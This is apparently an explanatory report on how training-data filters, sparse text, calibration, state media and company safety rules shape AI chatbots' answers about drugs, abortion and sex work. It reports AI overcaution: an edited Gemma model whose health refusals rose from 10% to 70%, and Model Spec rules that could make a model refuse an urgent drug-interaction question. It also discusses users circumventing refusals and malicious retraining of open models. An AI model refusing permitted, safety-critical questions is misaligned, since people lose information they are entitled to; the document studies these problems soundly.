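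The team also filtered pages by the words in their web addresses. A single "porn" was enough to remove a page, while milder words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" led to removal only if at least two appeared. The team chose this rule partly to spare medical and legal pages, but a page of safer-sex advice for escorts could easily have both "sex" and "escort" in its address.

The Falcon team used only ten of the Toulouse list's dozens of categories, including adult sites, dating and gambling but not drugs. They also removed Reddit, Wikipedia and the main US government archive of medical papers, because they assumed developers would add these from other collections. Training a model on RefinedWeb alone would therefore leave out both the medical literature on MDMA and the largest forums where people discuss taking it.

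*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer pipeline with a much broader rule, which, according to the paper's appendix, rejects any site that appears in any category of the Toulouse list. In that list, Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), the drug category has 1,066 entries and is described as "Sites relative to drugs", which could cover both a shop selling pills and a charity giving advice about them. The list also has 20 entries for sex education, with a note that such sites "can be misdetected as porn". That category seems meant to help administrators exempt these sites, but the FLUX rule would delete them. The list has no category for abortion.

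Taken literally, the rule would also delete thousands of news sites, 28 cooking sites and a set of educational sites that Prigent intended as a whitelist for French libraries. These deletions would be odd, which suggests that the actual code is narrower, and the main text of the FLUX paper mentions only adult sites. If the appendix is right, the damage depends on which drug sites are among the 1,066, because losing a few large advice services would matter more than losing hundreds of shops.

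Even the adult category contains many errors. In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) used it to label pages instead of deleting them, which let them check the results. It flagged 32,870 of about 52 million pages in their French sample. They read the first 100 flagged pages and judged 23 not pornographic. Most of these errors probably involved addresses that had once belonged to adult sites. About 3% of all flagged pages came from *Têtu*, a French LGBT magazine, and the researchers also found many educational pages that used explicit language. The list also seemed to miss a good deal of pornography.

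### Banned words

A word-list filter checks a page's text but ignores the context in which words appear. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers built from an April 2019 crawl. They deleted every page that contained any entry from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, where a false match would remove only one suggestion rather than a whole page.

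The word "sex" is on the list, so a page about the British study of MDMA deaths would fail this test if it mentioned that the researchers had matched cases by age and sex. Nearly any page on sex work or sex education would fail too, as would many pages on abortion and contraception. The list targets sexual and offensive language, so a page about drugs is more likely to pass, provided that it doesn't mention sex or contain swearing.

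*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The filter had cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion. That is about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the deleted pages were on average about three times as long as those that stayed. Some were no doubt long erotic stories. But a long page also has more chances to contain a word on the list, so the filter is more likely to remove detailed articles than short ones.

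Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The remaining 69% of pages were not necessarily harmless, because a cluster about politics can contain vicious abuse.

The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 and found that 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove. The sample is so small that either figure could be wrong by more than ten percentage points.

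The list removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of pages in what the researchers call White-aligned English. First-hand accounts of drug use and sex work are often informal, so the list may also remove them disproportionately, although the researchers did not examine them.

Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using word lists in this way, and some have. The Falcon team avoided word lists because they can block medical and legal pages. Gowtham and colleagues replaced the C4 list with rules that delete individual lines, and got 16% more text and a model that scored slightly higher on standard tests. They changed several things at once, so dropping the list may explain little of the improvement. Still, their result suggests that developers can do without it.

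### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It scores each new text, and the developer deletes any that score above a chosen threshold. In principle it can distinguish "sex" in a table of patients from "sex" in a threat.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found in a survey that developers seldom release their filters' code. They also tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers. They identified mentions of people in the text and calculated what share of them each filter would remove. Every toxicity classifier removed less than 1%. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

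The classifiers often flagged different sentences as toxic. One flagged 459 sentences, another 2,155 and a third 2,649. The second classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the third did. The text removed from a model's training data therefore depends partly on which classifier its developer chose.

The study counts named people, not topics. Overdose leaflets and anonymous accounts of abortion usually name nobody, so they would not show up in its figures. Any claim that the filters remove text on drugs or abortion at similar rates is therefore only an inference. The evidence about the sex trade is a little more direct. Among Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the top five in the unfiltered text.

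In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 individual sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that training-data filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so this is not the error rate for ordinary text.

All four filters in the study passed an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" and another for cannabis gummies. But one of them, the toxicity classifier used for an open corpus called Dolma, flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it. Advertisers write politely because they want customers, while medical and safety advice often has to be blunt about bodies, so a filter that flags unpleasant language can delete the advice and keep the advertisements.

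It is also unclear what a better filter should do with some of this text. The students wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities and to keep 22 others for making sex workers visible. Some of the advertisements they wanted to remove were very similar to ones they wanted to keep.

### Quality classifiers and page layout

Quality classifiers remove far more. A developer chooses examples of good writing, trains a classifier to tell them apart from random web pages, and deletes pages that look too different from the examples. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one classifier on Wikipedia and another on pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The first removed between 11% and 17% of mentions of people, depending on the group, and the second between 33% and 45%. This time the classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women.

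Neither classifier was good at removing abuse. The Wikipedia classifier kept about 90% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences. Quality classifiers also don't measure whether a page is true. The DEA's early warnings about touching fentanyl were inaccurate, but they would probably have passed because they were written in tidy official prose.

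FLUX has two quality classifiers and keeps a page if either approves. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the page's scores from the two, the rule is

*s*₁ ≥ 0.025 or *s*₂ ≥ 0.76.

The first classifier was trained on instructions with answers and on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The second favours pages that resemble the questions in nine standard tests of general knowledge, school science and common sense. Together they keep about 27% of the text that reaches them.

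A clear explanation of drug interactions has a reasonable chance of being kept under this rule, since one of the nine tests includes medicine. A rambling first-hand account of an obscure stimulant probably has less chance, because it resembles neither an explanation nor an exam question, though such accounts are often the only record there is. These are guesses based on how the classifiers work, as Gowtham and colleagues did not measure how filtering affected particular subjects.

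Rules about page layout can also remove text on drugs. FLUX rejects pages where digits make up more than 15% of the characters. Both FLUX and RefinedWeb delete lines that contain a single word, and discard the whole page if this sort of cleaning removes more than 5% of its words. These rules are meant to remove menus and spam, but they would probably also remove a dosage table or a chart of drug combinations with one name or number on each line. They don't single out drugs, and would treat a bus timetable the same way. But the loss is worse for drugs, because doses and combinations are among the things people most need to get right.

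### What laboratories disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open corpora, because the leading laboratories publish little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at reports published up to early 2025 and found that those on Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention a strategy for filtering harmful text. Google's report on Gemini mentioned "safety filtering" based on the company's policies but did not explain how it worked. Its report on Gemma, a family of smaller open models, referred only to rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content.

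A laboratory may filter its training data without reporting it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. Neil Rathi works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that filters exist, but they cannot check whether the filters remove a page about injecting heroin more safely.

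*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, points out that someone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The paper also warns that the same methods can be used to suppress a chosen subject deliberately. A careless word list can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

### The case for filtering and the cost to nearby knowledge

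Developers have good reasons to filter. When Gowtham and colleagues trained a small model on text filtered only by web address and language, it averaged 41.8 on their tests. Adding a standard set of page filters, including the C4 word list, cut the available text by 45% but raised the average to 44.2. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the gain came from the choice of pages.

Safety is another reason to filter training data. A model can learn to refuse dangerous questions, but users find ways around refusals, and anyone who can download a model can retrain it. Rathi and Radford argue that knowledge is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it. Users can extract much less about making a biological weapon from a model that never saw the instructions.

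*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested training-data filtering on text related to biological threats. Its filter uses a word list only to pick out suspicious documents. A classifier then reviews them, trained on examples that experts had sorted into threat-related text and ordinary biology. The C4 word list had no such second stage. According to Rathi and Radford, the filtered model was ten times more resistant to malicious retraining than models with the best safeguards added after training.

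Rathi and Radford tested whether such a filter also damages harmless related knowledge, using medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject. They removed medical text from a corpus of educational web pages, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest, and tested them on medicine, biology and unrelated subjects. The filtered models did about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly when the researchers removed individual medical words and phrases, and their scores on other subjects did not fall noticeably.

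In a series of smaller models, Rathi and Radford found that deleting whole documents reduced ability in biology more than deleting only the medical passages, for the same loss of medical ability. Most of the filters described above delete whole pages. Rathi and Radford also found that an inaccurate classifier can still be effective if the developer sets it to delete more, which gives a cautious developer a reason to delete harmless text too.

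Filtering has had a similar effect on models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from one such model, ESM3-open. Removing viral data from its training made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins.

These results are reassuring for someone who fears that a filter for biological weapons will ruin a model's grasp of biology, but less reassuring about the restricted subjects themselves. Advice on avoiding an overdose is part of the subject of illegal drugs, so a filter that successfully removed the subject would also remove the advice. The filtered models also kept answering questions, and one suggested cancer or heart disease when asked about dry lips.

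Repairing such a model could also take a lot of training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model at intervals to become worse at predicting it. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one as it did after filtering alone. This obstacle is welcome when the person retraining the model wants a weapon, but it would be just as great for a charity that wanted to teach an open model about drug safety.

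None of these experiments removed text specifically about illegal drugs, abortion or sex work, and the models were tiny by current standards. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the pages the word list deleted, so researchers could test the list's effect more directly by training the same model on each version and comparing the two models' answers about abortion.

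## How thin or one-sided text leads to wrong or overconfident answers

Nobody seems to have tested the C4 word list in this way, but Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did something similar with trivia in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They deleted pages about particular facts from C4, trained a model on what was left, and checked which questions about those facts it could no longer answer. Larger models and web search help much more with facts that are rare or missing in a corpus, which this experiment studied, than with errors that the corpus repeats.

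### Facts that appear too rarely

Kandpal and colleagues counted the pages in a training corpus that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They then compared this number with how often models answered correctly. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such pages and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

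The count of matching pages is crude. The researchers read one matching page for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the pages contained enough to answer the question. Ten matching pages may therefore include only three or four that give the answer.

The researchers had two reasons to doubt that rare facts are just harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching pages, while models did worst on them. The researchers also ran the retraining experiment, using a model with 4.8 billion parameters. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every matching page, which removed about 30% of C4. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching pages, but only slightly worse on those that had few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

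If a filter removes the only dozen pages about an obscure stimulant from the training data, the model's answers may hardly change, since it would have learned little from so few pages. The same filter could do more damage to answers about abortion, because there is much more text on that subject for the model to learn from.

Adding another corpus may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that the same trivia facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Drug forums might be an exception, since they cover details that other sites leave out.

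BLOOM is an old model, and current models contain far more knowledge. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of this research by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes persistent failures on rare and specialised facts.

### A lower limit on errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect such failures. Their result applies to base models, which have learned from a corpus but had no later training, and to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts. Roughly, the model's error rate on these facts will be at least as high as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.

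Suppose a corpus contains 200 statements about an obscure stimulant, each answering one question, and 60 of them answer questions that no other statement does. The share of facts seen once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, is 60/200, or 30%. By the rough version of the rule, a base model would get at least 30% of questions about the drug wrong.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 30% of the statements collected so far cover a fact that no other statement covers, the next statement has roughly a 30% chance of covering a new fact. The model has no basis for answering questions about facts missing from the sample, and if it guesses, it will nearly always be wrong.

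The exact result subtracts several terms:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The result holds with a probability of at least 99%.

With only 200 statements, the third term is about 4.7. Error rates can't exceed 1, so subtracting this term makes the lower limit negative, and the formula guarantees nothing about this drug. A useful guarantee would require pooling a very large number of facts. With 100 million examples, the same singleton rate, at least 100 wrong answers per question and perfect calibration, the lower limit on the error rate is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.015, or about 26.5%.

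The formula is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions because they have only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 2. Kalai and colleagues' separate result for multiple-choice questions depends on how well the model can separate true statements from false ones, not on the singleton rate. The safety of taking MDMA with a particular antidepressant is close to a yes-or-no question. The answer also isn't arbitrary, since a model that has learned how monoamine oxidase inhibitors work could infer the danger without having seen that exact pair. The theory applies better to facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular batch of pills contained.

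The limit doesn't apply to a model that declines to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers give models little reason to decline, because most tests award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. They propose including a confidence threshold *t* in the test instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and should decline.

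Announcing such penalties may not be enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models under increasing penalties for errors. The models' stated confidence remained a useful guide to which answers were right, but they still failed to decline to answer when that confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty.

### Errors that outnumber their corrections

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. The best model tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if larger models are better at imitating the web, including its misconceptions.

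Those results are out of date for current chatbots. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces errors of this kind, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A developer who knows that touching fentanyl is not deadly can teach the model that, even if many news stories claimed otherwise. But developers have to notice an error before they can correct it, and they are more likely to notice a famous myth than a wrong dose that several websites have copied from each other.

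The most common answer can also be wrong for the person asking, even when it is right for most people. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this with childhood vaccines. They collected 1,128 official dose timings from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, when a child should have each dose. The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language.

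For the 487 timings that differed from the American ones, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o gave the correct local answer only 8% of the time when the country was home to 60% of the language's speakers, and about 17% of the time when it was home to 98%. These models date from 2023 and 2024. The American schedule is correct for the United States but wrong for a parent in a country with a different one. Abortion law also varies by place, so someone could get an accurate account of the wrong country's rules.

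### How well confidence matches accuracy

Errors do less harm if the model signals doubt. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n* is the number of answers and *n*ᵦ is the number in group *b*.

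A model might answer ten questions about a drug, six with 90% confidence and four with 50% confidence. If it gets three of the six and two of the four right, its accuracy is 50% in both groups. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.4 in the first group and 0 in the second. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24.

A model that also gets five of the ten right but states 50% confidence every time would have zero calibration error, yet its confidence wouldn't help the user tell which five answers to trust. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that after a statistical correction, Jais, an Arabic-English model, had a low calibration error, but its confidence was almost the same for every question and barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

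Base models tend to be well calibrated, because training rewards them for assigning accurate probabilities to text. Later training can undo this. Charts that OpenAI published in 2023, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it much less well afterwards. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was also better calibrated than the chat version, and that its answers depended less on how a question was worded.

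*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training still harms calibration because developers optimise for accuracy and rarely measure anything else. It also cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

The confidence a chatbot states in words is often the least reliable kind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for adjusted internal probabilities. The stated figures still contained useful information, since a correction fitted to other questions reduced their error to 0.032 or less. However, someone who asks a chatbot about ecstasy sees its stated confidence without that correction.

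Unadjusted internal probabilities can also be badly wrong. In the Arabic and English medical study, the open model Qwen was more than 99% confident on 68.9% of the English questions, but got only 65.6% of those right.

Newer models are better on the whole. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that two were better calibrated than its human tester. Larger size and more reasoning generally helped, but some newer models did worse than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

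*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as tasks became harder. Questions about thinly documented drugs are likely to be hard for a model, so its answers to them may be especially overconfident. However, no published work appears to have measured calibration specifically on illegal drugs, abortion or sex work.

There is some evidence from medicine that stigma can affect calibration. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) added one sentence about a patient's sexual orientation to medical exam questions where it should not have changed the answer. On open-ended questions, describing the patient as homosexual worsened GPT-5.1's calibration and lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for "heterosexual". In one case, GPT-5.1 switched from the correct cause of a patient's kidney failure to one linked to HIV, which nothing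 in the question supported, and remained highly confident. These results show that a stigmatised detail about a patient can affect a model's answers, but not how well calibrated a model is when the whole question is about heroin.

Anyone testing models' confidence on restricted subjects will have to account for how hard the questions are. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared models' confidence in English and in African languages. On one test, the confidence gap almost disappeared once the researchers narrowed the English questions to a harder set, which the models answered only as accurately as the questions in African languages. A similar gap between questions about ketamine and questions about ibuprofen might mean only that the ketamine questions were harder.

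### Evidence from state-controlled media

No study has traced a drug law's effect on published text through to a chatbot's answers. The nearest causal evidence is about government control of the news, which was Waight and colleagues' main subject. Five of their six studies were about China.

Researchers assembled about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted through an official app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages, for documents that shared long runs of wording with them. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the Chinese part and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official addresses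 would have missed most of them.

Commercial models had apparently learned from similar text. When the researchers gave them the first half of a distinctive state phrase, the models completed it almost word for word 3% to 10% of the time.

In the third study, an experiment, researchers took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained copies of it further. Some copies were trained on scripted news, and others on unscripted state news about the same topics and dates or on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then had the same standard training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's government, a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Scripted news had a stronger effect than either comparison text. When asked whether China was an autocracy,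 the original model answered that it was, while the copy trained on the most scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

The remaining studies tested commercial models for the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared answers GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Questions from real users gave similar results. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

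A reviewer of the paper objected that the training experiment used a small model and far more concentrated propaganda than a commercial model's training data would contain. Waight and colleagues accept that they can't reproduce commercial training, and base their argument on the six studies taken together. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, and the later studies show that commercial models give answers consistent with such a shift.

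The finding applies only partly to prohibition and stigma. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Official drug warnings may well meet the first two conditions, but those in English clearly fail the third, because they compete with medical journals, reform campaigns and drug forums. A stronger effect is more likely in a language spoken mainly in one country that punishes people for publishing safer-use advice, but nobody has tested this.

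Some developers already treat legal suppression as a problem with their data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian text on certain topics. They argued that this text presented a single viewpoint because laws suppressed the alternatives, not because people in Russia agreed.

Stigma resembles the Chinese case even less, because nobody coordinates it. People who are ashamed of using drugs may publish little, but what they publish isn't identical. Waight and colleagues also measured how favourable answers were, and an unfavourable answer about a drug can still be accurate.

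### Larger models, reasoning and web search

Larger models retain more rare facts. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rarely mentioned facts. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia, because Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored so many of them. But making a model larger can't supply a safe dose for a drug if nobody has established one.

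Making a model larger does less to reduce slant, and may increase it. In Waight and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus favoured China's government in Chinese more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet did (88.2% against 68.8%). Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the main tests on current models in *state media llm*. These models completed state-media phrases much more often than the older models had, and every one still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

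Reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts it has stored. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* also found that the stated confidence of reasoning models tracked their accuracy more closely. Reasoning might also help a model notice that a claim about fentanyl conflicts with how skin absorbs drugs. It helps less with arbitrary facts, such as what was in a batch of pills.

A large model trained on plentiful text can still fail to apply what it knows. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, two legal and thoroughly documented painkillers. The models answered between 44.8% and 62.2% of the questions correctly, and approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of doses that broke the rules on the label. In one family of models, increasing the size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy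 by less than five percentage points. The newest model, GPT-5.6-terra, scored only 54.8%, partly because it often called a forbidden dose unclear, which is a much safer mistake than approving it. Poor answers about dosing an illegal drug therefore can't be blamed on thin text without first comparing them with answers about well-documented legal drugs.

Web search is the most promising remedy for missing facts, because the model can look up what it never learned. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend much less on how often a fact had appeared in training, although retrieval itself worked slightly less well for rare facts. Giving the models in the painkiller study label information also improved their accuracy, but it sometimes made them fail to notice that a question left out details, such as when the person had taken the last dose.

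Search can make answers worse if the pages it returns are slanted. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and supplied passages from either Wikipedia or state media. Wikipedia improved factual accuracy in seven of eight set-ups. State media reduced it in eight of 16 and improved it in two.

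The comparison favors Wikipedia, because Li and colleagues used it as the answer key, and a model that has just read Wikipedia will naturally agree with it. The four models were also old, all released in 2024. The drop with state media is still informative, because the same models were closer to the answer key without any search.

When Li and colleagues gave the models passages from every country that claimed a territory, the models' answers became more consistent across languages, but their factual accuracy was at its lowest. A chatbot that draws on one campaign site from each side of the abortion debate may similarly sound balanced but get the medical facts wrong.

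Search results also depend on which sites allow crawlers. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state-funded news in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They attribute the latest increase mainly to independent broadcasters blocking the crawlers. If medical journals block crawlers or charge for access while campaign sites stay free, search results on abortion and drugs could become similarly unbalanced.

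## How company rules and safety training change the answers

A chatbot may have learned which antidepressants are dangerous to combine with MDMA and still reply with a general warning about drugs, or refuse to answer. This can happen because developers train their models to follow company rules about how to answer, and because they often run separate software that blocks certain questions or replies.

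### From a written rule to a habit

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training of GPT-5 in unusual detail. Each safety-related question in the training set belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or erotic content, and each category has a written policy that separates safe replies from unsafe ones.

The researchers create example replies by giving a reasoning model a question and the policy, and telling it to consult the policy before answering. They record its reasoning and reply, and a second model filters out the unsafe examples. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the new model on the remaining examples, so it learns to reason as if it had been given the policy.

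Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes replies, other models score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. After many rounds, the model has settled into answering some questions, adding warnings to others and declining the rest.

This stage scores replies on how well they obey the policy and how helpful they are, with no separate score for factual accuracy. A reply that tells everyone on any antidepressant never to take MDMA might score well because it obeys the policy and sounds responsible. But it doesn't distinguish monoamine oxidase inhibitors, which can be fatal with MDMA, from more common antidepressants. Someone who takes a monoamine oxidase inhibitor may dismiss the warning because their friends have taken MDMA on a common antidepressant without trouble.

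Teaching a model to refuse one kind of request can also make it refuse others. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edited the parameters of a small version of Google's Gemma so that it would refuse more sexual requests. Its refusal rate for those requests rose from 55% to 95%, but its rate for health requests also rose, from 10% to 70%. All the requests came from a collection of unsafe ones, so some of the extra refusals may have been right. The health set was also tiny, probably about ten requests, since every figure for it is a multiple of ten. Ordinary safety training works differently from this kind of editing, but a similar spillover from sex to health would be a concern in a model that has to answer questions about contraception.

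Some refusals do not come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers: a classifier that stops a request before or during the reply, a refusal that the model writes, and a filter that checks the finished reply. If the classifier or the filter is blocking questions about ecstasy, giving the model better text about ecstasy will not help.

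### Rules on drugs, sex and abortion

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Most harm-reduction workers would share that aim. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which is awkward on restricted subjects because professional norms may call for frank advice about things that social norms may condemn.

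Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same "red lines" and essentially the same order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. He noticed that OpenAI now explains its highest-level rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. These aims can conflict when someone asks how to take an illegal drug less dangerously, because the advice reduces physical harm but also assists illegal drug use.

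The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has detailed rules on drugs. The model must never give a recipe for methamphetamine with quantities, temperatures or times, though it may describe the drug in general terms and point out its dangers and legal status. It also must not give "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit activities. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should stick to neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions and calculations. These are root-level rules, so neither users nor organisations building on the model, such as a harm-reduction charity, can override them.

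Few people would object to the methamphetamine example, but advice on how to weigh out a powder or how long to wait before a second dose is harder to classify. It is detailed, actionable and about an illegal activity, so a strict reading would forbid it. But OpenAI also promises ChatGPT users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", and this advice surely qualifies. Under the Spec, the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, which in a chat probably means saying less.

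The wording of a question can also change the answer. OpenAI tells the model to refuse when a user reveals illicit intent, even if it would have given the same information in another context, because helping "would be an implicit endorsement". Someone who asks whether MDMA interacts with antidepressants reveals no such intent, but someone who writes that they are taking MDMA tonight, and names their antidepressant, reveals an intent to break the law along with the details needed for a good answer. A model that followed this rule literally would refuse the second person, who needs the answer more urgently. How often this happens would have to be measured, since OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document containing the rule. OpenAI also tells the model to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and never to question users about their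 purpose in order to decide whether to refuse.

The rules on sex are less restrictive. The model should not write erotica, but scientific, medical and artistic contexts are exempt, and OpenAI counts refusing a plain question about what happens during intercourse as a violation. Non-graphic sex education is allowed even when it concerns minors. The ban on erotica is a system-level rule, one step below root, so OpenAI can vary it by product or by the user's age, but outside developers can't. The company wrote in 2025 that it was exploring ways to permit erotica in age-appropriate settings.

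The rule most likely to affect answers about abortion is the one on local law. OpenAI wants its models to operate within the law wherever people use them. If the law requires a model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. A user in a country that banned information about abortion pills should therefore at least learn that the answer was incomplete. The Spec also covers abortion as a political subject. For example, the model must decline to write a letter persuading a particular demographic group to support abortion bans.

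In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that call for extra care in several areas, including dangerous activities and substances (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). ChatGPT now estimates whether a user is under 18, and an adult wrongly classified as a minor has to prove their age to get the adult rules. Someone asking about ecstasy may be reluctant to do that.

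OpenAI's separate usage policies govern what customers may do with its products. The October 2025 version bars tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, but OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed.

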